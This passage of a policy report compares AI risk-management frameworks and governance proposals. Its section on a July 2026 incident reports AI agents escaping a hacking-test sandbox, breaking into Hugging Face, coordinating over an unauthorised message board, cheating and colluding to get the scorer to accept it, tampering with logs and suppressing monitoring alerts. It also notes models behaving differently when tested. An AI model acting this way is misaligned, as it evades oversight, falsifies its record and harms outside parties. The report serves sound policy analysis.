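| UNESCO Recommendation | Not named | Security in general | Humans make life-and-death decisions | Mass surveillance, social scoring, disinformation |
| Hiroshima code | Named | Named | Models that copy themselves | Threats to democratic values |
| EU code of practice | Named | Named | Named | Partly, through harmful manipulation |
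| White House Accord | Named | Named | Models that enter computer systems in unintended ways | Not named |
| Framework Convention | Not named | Not named | Human oversight in general | Its main subject, with human rights |

Under the NIST AI RMF, development should stop safely when catastrophic risks are present. This rule applies to all four risks, even if the catastrophe isn't imminent, but NIST doesn't define "catastrophic". NIST also notes that AI risks can be long-term or improbable, but doesn't explain how unlikely a catastrophe has to be before a developer may continue.

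The Hiroshima code has the most complete list of dangers, including models that train other models and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. But developers only have to pay attention to these risks, and the code contains no thresholds.

ISO/IEC 42001 names none of the four. A developer could include a pandemic in its assessment of foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. They also point out that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

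Coverage of gradual harm may get worse. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. California's SB 53 doesn't cover gradual harm, because it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

### Why ordinary risk management struggles

Ordinary risk management relies heavily on records of past failures. The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Airlines fly enough hours to check this rate against actual failures.

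Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. Five years without one would be weak evidence of safety, because even with a 45 percent yearly risk, there would be a 5 percent chance of no catastrophe in that time. Researchers would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000. New models also replace old ones within months, so a good record may not apply to the next model.

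Irreversible harm is a second difficulty. The hospital with the sepsis alert could switch it off after a quarter of poor results, find the fault and improve the system. ISO/IEC 42001 depends on this kind of correction, which would be of little use after a pandemic.

The company that profits from a model usually also decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a release would earn a company $500 million but carries a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. The release is profitable for the company even though the expected harm is twice what it earns. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no established mechanism exists for checking such decisions before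 release.

Risks add up across organisations. Campos and colleagues illustrate a risk tolerance with a yearly chance of no more than 10 percent that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one such attack would be 41 percent a year. To keep the total at 10 percent, each would have to stay at about 2 percent. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as a total for society, so someone would have to divide it among the developers, and no one is currently responsible for doing so.

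Gradual harm is even harder to attribute to any one developer. If people read summaries from dozens of chatbots instead of visiting local newspapers' websites, hundreds of those newspapers could close, and each developer could truthfully report that its own chatbot had not caused any of the closures.

### How a risk score can hide a catastrophe

Many organisations score a risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Neither NIST nor ISO requires this method, but Bengio and colleagues report that some AI developers include basic likelihood-and-impact tables in their safety frameworks. The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate the method for the pandemic above and for a chatbot that gives customers the wrong opening hours.

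| | Wrong opening hours | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 5 | 1 |
| Severity score | 2 | 5 |
| Risk score | 10 | 5 |
| Expected events per year | 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| Harm per event | $20 | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm per year | $2 million | $1 billion |

The wrong opening hours get twice the score of the pandemic, although their expected harm is 500 times smaller. This happens because the scale compresses differences in severity. The pandemic does 500 billion times more harm per event, but its severity score is only two and a half times higher.

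An organisation could multiply the real quantities instead of the scores, but the ranking would then depend on a probability that nobody knows, as it does for a research funder. If the chance of the pandemic were one in 100 million, the nuisance would again rank higher.

A simpler fix is to take possible catastrophes out of the ranking. For example, a company could send every risk that might plausibly kill more than 1,000 people to a separate review, whatever its score. Reviewers would still need to decide which scenarios are plausible, but a large number of minor complaints could no longer lower the priority of a possible catastrophe.

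### The Berkeley profile

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI*, by Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of general-purpose models. Version 1.1, which seems to be the latest, came out in January 2025.

The Berkeley profile keeps NIST's four functions but adds guidance on severe risks. NIST leaves risk tolerance entirely to the organisation, while the profile advises developers to set thresholds that would prevent unacceptable risks. It also advises them to work out whether a model could have severe or catastrophic effects, have red teams attack it, and use the results to decide whether to go ahead at all.

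The profile makes NIST's process much more useful to a frontier developer, which would otherwise have to work out how 72 general subcategories apply to, for example, a model that can provide detailed information about viruses. It doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the developer still chooses the thresholds and using the profile is voluntary.

### Turning risk tolerance into measurements

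Campos and colleagues go further towards numbers. They work mainly at SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' safety frameworks. Their method has three main steps:

1. Set a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a size of harm per year.
2. Translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold, the key risk indicator, measures how dangerous the model is. The other, the key control indicator, measures how well the safeguards work.
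3. Whenever the model reaches the first threshold, make sure that the safeguards meet the second. If they can't, put development on hold.

In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model solves 60 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The developer must then protect it at a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year.

A simplified calculation shows how the thresholds depend on each other. Suppose criminals could misuse the model only by stealing it, and experts estimate that a theft would have a 20 percent chance of leading to $500 million in damage. To keep the yearly risk of that damage at 1 percent, the company must keep the yearly chance of theft at or below 5 percent. If the next model is better at hacking and the estimate rises from 20 to 50 percent, the limit on theft falls to 2 percent. A company whose best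 security leaves a 3 percent chance of theft could develop the first model but would have to stop work on the second.

The calculation is only as accurate as the experts' estimate. If their answers ranged from 5 to 60 percent, the limit on theft could range from 20 down to 1.7 percent. Campos and colleagues recommend structured expert surveys based on measurements, but concede that linking test scores to real-world harm is still hard.

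They also recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when a company is under less pressure to meet a release date. Developers would keep measuring during training, since a model could escape control before release. For models that are already dangerous, developers would need positive evidence of safety, but as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance for language models.

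Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation, and that developers should publish their own until then. A published tolerance of 1 percent a year would at least give critics a specific number to dispute.

### What developers do in practice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

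Bengio and colleagues describe company safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management now in use. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. They typically contain "if-then commitments", under which a company adds safeguards if a model's abilities reach a certain threshold. In 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

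Similar labels in different frameworks can have quite different consequences:

- **OpenAI:** "High" requires safeguards and security controls, while "Critical" requires a halt to further development until these meet a stricter standard.
- **Meta:** "High" means the company doesn't release the model, and "Critical" means it stops development.
- **Nvidia:** the highest of five scores requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

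Few frameworks include numerical limits on risk, as SaferAI also found. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public. Bengio and colleagues therefore find only limited evidence that current practices reduce harm.

Testing has also become less reliable. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each, so a dangerous model could pass. Bengio and colleagues explain how several independent safeguards can catch what one misses, though they recommend no single solution. They add that this approach may help less with systemic risks than with accidents and misuse.

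### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities and ran the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. While trying to do well on the test, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release.

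Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the incident the first real-world case of AI escaping human control in the way researchers had feared. The immediate damage was limited, but it could have been far worse if the target had been a hospital or a power grid.

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that AI agents had compromised an internal service and took it offline. Hacking tests resumed two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, contacted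 Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

None of the voluntary frameworks legally required OpenAI to act, but they still offer a standard for judging its conduct.

| Provision | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments: assess severe risks before release | It was testing hacking ability when the incident happened | Yes |
| NIST Measure 2.6: show that the system can fail safely | Its models escaped the sandbox | No |
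| NIST Manage 2.4: switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | It let the test continue after the June alert | Not in time |
| NIST Manage 4.3: tell affected people about incidents | It contacted Hugging Face a day after noticing suspicious activity | Yes, but Hugging Face had found the attack first |
| NIST rule on stopping safely | It paused some training afterwards | Only after the harm |

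OpenAI's own thresholds didn't prevent the incident either. OpenAI says it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking, one level below the rating that would have required a halt. Its framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but had no separate category for loss of control. The company also explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, so it did not monitor some tests in which models used tools.

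#### What outside investigators found

Three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that co-ordinated for days through an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

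The agents were therefore pursuing high scores rather than trying to harm Hugging Face. That is only partly reassuring, since developers routinely train models to get high scores. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

OpenAI let the investigators publish, and they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the June decision to let the test continue, so the public knows about it mainly from OpenAI's own report. An independent investigator should be able to choose which dates to investigate.

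#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

In August, OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for its next model, Astra. As its framework required, it slowed development until it had better safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed the rating, the first of its kind, in *Path to Astra* and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

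The delay is good evidence that a voluntary threshold can slow a leading developer. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and a company under less scrutiny might interpret the same threshold more loosely. According to the California lawsuit described by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

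### Better processes or binding limits?

Supporters of process standards can point out that much of the July incident was a failure to follow good practice. An organisation that applied NIST's Manage 2.4 strictly would probably have stopped the test in June. The Berkeley profile and Campos and colleagues' indicators also show that developers can extend existing standards to severe risks without waiting for a new law.

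The case for binding limits starts with incentives. OpenAI let the test run despite having an on-call team, an alert and a published framework. Anthropic has retreated from a promise to pause, and KQED cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such promises. Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission before training or testing the most dangerous models, and would lose it after a serious breach.

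California's experience shows that even a binding law may not cover a dangerous incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the July incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law generally requires a report only if someone is killed or injured or the harm is catastrophic, and according to KQED, it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

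Enforcement is uncertain too. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Doing so may have violated SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

In November, California sued OpenAI under its much older public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the public. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

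Licensing is difficult in practice because a regulator needs a reliable test to decide who gets a licence. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, the regulator could approve a dangerous one. A licence required only for public release would also have missed the research prototype behind most of the July attack. Smaller companies might struggle with the cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the same concern about OpenAI's proposal that California require monitoring while companies train and test models. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

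Some binding rules don't depend on estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A law could require developers to monitor every test in which a capable model uses tools, stop the test if the model escapes, and report the escape even if nobody is hurt. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. These rules would have applied in June, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

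The two approaches can also be combined. Members of the Berkeley team wrote in Tech Policy Press that governments should establish criteria for unacceptable risk, make safety standards mandatory and give regulators the power to enforce them. Regulators could then set the limits, and the team's profile could supply much of the technical detail. This is the better arrangement for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because a developer's mistake could harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk.

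Licensing models would do much less to protect institutions. A regulator could refuse a licence for one dangerous model, but if dozens of ordinary chatbots were driving local newspapers out of business, it would have no single model to refuse. Governments would have to monitor the institutions themselves, for example by counting how many towns still have a reporter at council meetings, and act when the number falls.

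## How can the frameworks last through political and technical change?

The frameworks that are easiest to update are also the easiest for a single government to rewrite. NIST can revise its AI RMF without the agreement of anyone outside the US government, and the White House has told it what to remove. No government can rewrite the OECD Recommendation or a treaty alone, but one government can often stop the others from improving them.

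### Who can change each text

| Text | Who can change it | Usual pace | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | NIST, by itself or on White House instructions | Formal review by 2028, or earlier if NIST chooses | The president, or Congress by passing a law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies, by vote | Review within five years, then often two or three years for a revision | More than a quarter of all votes cast, or more than a third of participating members |
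| OECD Recommendation | The OECD's Council | Adopted in 2019, revised in 2023 and 2024 | Any OECD member |
| Framework Convention | The states that have joined and the Council of Europe | Probably many years | Any state that has joined |

NIST's procedure is the most flexible. A minor change would produce version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0. In its Roadmap, NIST planned to work with programme evaluation specialists to find out how well the framework works, and to use the results in later versions. It also planned to keep the text aligned with ISO and IEC standards.

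ISO's members have to review ISO/IEC 42001 by the end of 2028 and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Revising a standard involves most of the same stages as writing a new one. ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management, came out in 2009 and didn't get a second edition until 2018. At that pace, ISO/IEC 42001 would keep its 2023 text until 2032.

Short amendments are quicker than full revisions. In February 2024 ISO amended its main management system standards, including those for quality and information security, to require organisations to consider whether climate change is relevant to them. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The United States has only one vote in ISO, so it couldn't have removed ISO's wording by itself.

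NIST is also trying to speed up the early stages of standard-setting. In a pilot project, it writes a "zero draft", collects public comments and offers the revised text to a standards body. MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026) reports that the first full draft, released in July, contains templates for describing datasets and models. Starting from NIST's text could save a committee months of drafting, but the national bodies would still have to vote.

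The OECD normally decides by consensus, so any of its 38 members could have blocked the 2024 passage on overriding dangerous systems and could now block its removal. Adherents from outside the OECD, such as Saudi Arabia, have no vote.

Treaties are the slowest of these frameworks to change. An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The Council's update to its 1981 data protection treaty opened for signature in October 2018 and was still not in force seven years later.

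### The political revision of the NIST AI RMF

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST revise its framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan presented this as a way to protect free speech. Although the plan was not an executive order, NIST is part of the executive branch and accepted the task.

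More than sixteen months later, NIST had not published the revised framework. NIST (2026) listed it among its future work in slides for an advisory committee in March, and still describes a new version as in progress on its website. Version 1.0 remains the current text.

How much the framework changes will depend on how literally NIST reads the instruction. The executive summary doesn't contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", but it does mention risks to the planet, sustainability and "inequitable" outcomes. A literal revision would keep those passages, while a broad one might remove them along with Measure 2.12, the subcategory on environmental impact.

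The 2020 statute behind the framework limits how far NIST can go in removing fairness and bias, because it lists both among the properties that NIST has to define. Testing a hospital's sepsis alert separately for each ethnic group is a way to find errors, not a diversity programme, but a nervous official might still delete the advice that prompts such a test.

Supporters of the revision can argue that voters choose a president partly to decide what agencies publish, and that the first version reflected the priorities of the officials in office in 2023. This argument is fair where the text expresses values, but it is a poor reason to change technical advice on testing, which should depend on evidence. If each new administration edits the framework, companies may also prefer to wait until after the next election to adapt to it. NIST could reduce these problems by publishing its test methods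 separately from its statements of values.

Users have some protection because nobody can recall their copies of version 1.0. A supplier whose contract names that version must keep following it. The Texas safe harbour, by contrast, would change with any revision of NIST's Generative AI Profile.

### What the new name changes

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that US agencies call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) changed the government's vocabulary much faster. He had asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order mentions no other consultation.

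| Text | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| New federal letters, websites, reports and policy papers | Agencies write "Super Intelligence" as far as the law permits |
| Federal regulations, contracts, grants and reports issued earlier | None, unless an agency later amends them |
| Federal statutes | None, unless Congress amends them |
| State laws, ISO standards and OECD texts | None |

The order defines Super Intelligence (SI) as whatever federal law already calls AI, and it doesn't widen or narrow any existing rule. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". A spam filter therefore counts as SI in a federal memorandum. The statute closely follows the OECD's 2019 definition, so the meaning of the new American term comes from an intergovernmental text. The statute has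 kept the words "human-defined", which the OECD dropped in 2023.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI, which only Congress can enact. The Democratic representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep saying "AI" except for models that are close to superintelligence in the usual sense (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). California's governor has also ordered state agencies to keep using the term "AI".

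NIST has so far ended up using both terms. Its AI programme is now the "SI Program", but users of the framework still write to the "NIST AI RMF Team", and one heading begins "Using AI" while the sentence below it begins "Using SI". The NCCoE, a NIST centre, is writing a cybersecurity profile that is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) applies the new term to an event held in May, four months before the order, so someone who searches for "AI incidents" might now miss the report. More than 400 people attended the workshop, and the report calls for clearer responsibilities between those who develop, deploy and use a model when something goes wrong.

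The technical content has changed less. In November NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning systems, open for comment until 18 December. Its terminology is consistent with the research literature apart from the new label, so an engineer in Germany or Japan could still use it.

Dickey's *AI by any other name?* advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies, since their contracts and internal policies will go on saying "AI". A company that supplies the government could solve much of this by adding a sentence to its contracts giving both terms the same meaning. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), warns that federal terms could also come to differ from those in international standards and state laws. For example, if NIST reissued its profile under a new title, a Texas court might have to decide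 whether this was still the "most recent version" of the document that the Texas law names. The court would probably decide that it was, but a company would have to pay lawyers to argue the point.

The new name could do more harm in debates about severe risks. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which people in the field mean AI far beyond human ability. If a bill banned "Super Intelligence" without defining it and a court applied the order's definition, the ban would cover spam filters. Long-term rules should therefore describe the abilities they cover rather than rely on the name.

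### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN has tried to build institutions that can keep up with AI without writing binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report. Its mandate excludes military AI. Its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, so the panel could report that tests for biological risk are unreliable, but it couldn't recommend that governments license AI models. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country.

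Governments discuss the panel's findings at the dialogue, along with topics such as human rights, open-source models and help for countries that lack computing power. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel's first report was due in time for the Geneva meeting, about five months after the Assembly appointed the members. This short schedule suits AI better than the five to seven years the UN's climate panel takes for a full assessment, but it leaves little time for original analysis. The separate *International AI Safety Report* already covers some of the same topics.

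The United States opposes a strong UN role. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. According to Wiley, Kratsios told the Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation.

China voted for the panel and wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance. In July 2025 it also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. China would gain influence in either body, but its support means that one of the two leading AI powers backs the UN institutions.

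**Developing countries** mostly supported the panel too. Many of them care at least as much about access to computers, data and training as about restricting advanced models. The dialogue gives them a seat that they lacked in the G7 and the OECD, but it doesn't pay for that access. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General asked for a $3 billion fund to help them.

The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so the panel can continue without its approval. But American companies hold much of the evidence the panel needs, including unpublished test results, and the panel can't compel them to share it. It may end up knowing a lot about AI's effects on jobs and schools but little about the most dangerous models.

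### Three older regimes that began as soft law

#### The OECD privacy guidelines

In 1980 the OECD adopted guidelines on personal data that set out eight principles. For example, an organisation should collect data for a stated purpose and let people see and correct what it holds about them. The OECD first revised the guidelines in 2013 and kept all eight principles.

The guidelines lasted partly because their wording didn't depend on any technology. A rule that people may correct their records works for paper files as well as for a cloud database. The guidelines also helped businesses that wanted to move data between countries without meeting incompatible laws. Australia based its 1988 Privacy Act on them. From 1995 the EU added pressure by restricting transfers of personal data to countries with inadequate protection.

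The OECD's AI principles are worded as generally as its privacy guidelines and could last just as long. But a developer can't work out when to stop training a model from the principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, whereas a company can work out fairly directly from a privacy principle what to do when a customer asks for a file. The privacy guidelines have also lasted without every government acting on them, since the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

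#### The Basel accords

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has no legal power over banks. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $100 million in home loans, weighted at 50 percent, and $100 million in company loans, weighted at 100 percent, has weighted assets of $150 million. It therefore needs $12 million in capital to absorb losses.

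More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule. Each already had a supervisor that could make it binding at home. The United States and Britain had also agreed on a common approach in 1987, which put pressure on other countries that wanted access to their markets. The committee has revised the accord repeatedly. The 2004 version, Basel II, let large banks use their own models to calculate some risk weights.

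This turned out to be a serious weakness. In the summer of 2007 the British bank Northern Rock got permission to use its own models, which lowered its capital requirement, and announced a higher dividend. That September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The bank's main problem was its dependence on short-term borrowing, which the capital rule hardly covered. After the financial crisis, Basel III raised capital requirements and added rules on this kind of borrowing.

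AI has no accepted equivalent of the 8 percent ratio, and few countries have a supervisor that can inspect a frontier developer. The lesson about self-assessment still applies, because frontier developers choose their own thresholds and run most of the tests, much as Northern Rock calculated its own risks. Northern Rock, however, needed a supervisor's approval for its method. Bank supervisors could also learn from a crisis and tighten the rules afterwards, but an engineered pandemic could do too much harm for that approach to be acceptable for AI.

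#### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It published forty recommendations the next year, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, although these are not a treaty.

FATF's main tool is peer review. Experts from other countries study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks and interview officials and banks. They rate both the laws and how well they work in practice. FATF's members then discuss and publish the experts' report. A country with serious weaknesses may go on a public "grey list", and foreign banks then often treat customers from that country with more suspicion. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the list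 and changed many of its laws and practices to get off it.

FATF's pressure is much less effective on powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who really owns companies, but FATF did not put it on the grey list. Partly because of the review, Congress passed a law to fix the problem. The law took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury, under a new administration, exempted American companies from it.

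The same problem would be worse for AI, because the two countries with the most advanced developers are also the hardest to pressure. A grey list also works because countries need finance and banks everywhere control access to it. No comparable group decides whether a country with weak AI rules can do business abroad.

### Proposals for durable AI governance

#### International standards as a base

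Governments could build their AI laws on the same ISO and IEC standards, as several already do in part. A change of government in one country would then leave the shared technical text unchanged, and a company could use much of the same evidence to show compliance in each country. This is the most practical proposal, since the standards and the committees already exist.

The main weakness of relying on standards is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe. This deficit would grow if one committee decided for dozens of countries how many more errors a hiring tool may make with one accent than with another. Governments could avoid this by taking test methods from the standards and setting the limits themselves.

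#### Peer review

Officials from several countries could examine how another country supervises AI, following the model of FATF's reviews. Reviewers in South Korea, for example, might ask how many companies the ministry had inspected and what it found. This would be far more informative than the OECD's count of policy initiatives. The OECD already has long experience of reviewing its members' economic policies.

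Critics can object that a review without a penalty is easy to ignore, as the American case shows. Reviewers would also see a government's laws and inspection records but not the models themselves, so they could give a good rating to a country whose leading developer was hiding a dangerous model. Peer review would therefore suit hospitals, employers and welfare agencies better than frontier developers.

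#### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators are meant to keep up with technical change. For example, if a legislature capped the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve, the regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the cap, such as software that constantly samples the bank's transactions. When the technology changed, they could change their methods without waiting for a new statute. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, and governments could recognise one another's tests.

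The trouble is that companies would choose and pay their own regulators. Before 2008, credit rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments audit the regulators against the required outcomes. This is convincing for fraud or hiring, where an auditor can count thousands of results a year, but it fails for catastrophes, because a careless regulator could have a perfect record until the first one. Hadfield and Clark do not expect the model to work in all circumstances.

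#### A framework treaty with later protocols

States could first agree on general duties and add specific limits in later protocols, as they did for the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention contained hardly any firm obligations, but two years later the Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that damage ozone. A two-thirds majority of its parties, including most developed and most developing countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change then binds every party without new ratifications.

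That last feature would be very useful for AI. If a treaty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and developers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of that, the parties could lower the threshold within months. A single government couldn't block the change, though it could under the Council of Europe's treaty.

However, the states with frontier developers would have to join first, and the United States currently rejects much weaker arrangements. General duties also don't guarantee effective limits later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States signed but never ratified. Ozone was an easier problem because manufacturers soon had substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas a company has no substitute for its most capable model.

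A treaty of this kind is still the best design for severe risks, because it combines binding limits with a way to update them. Governments could prepare now by agreeing on how to measure dangerous abilities and who may inspect the results. They would then have a draft ready if a serious incident or a different American government made agreement possible.
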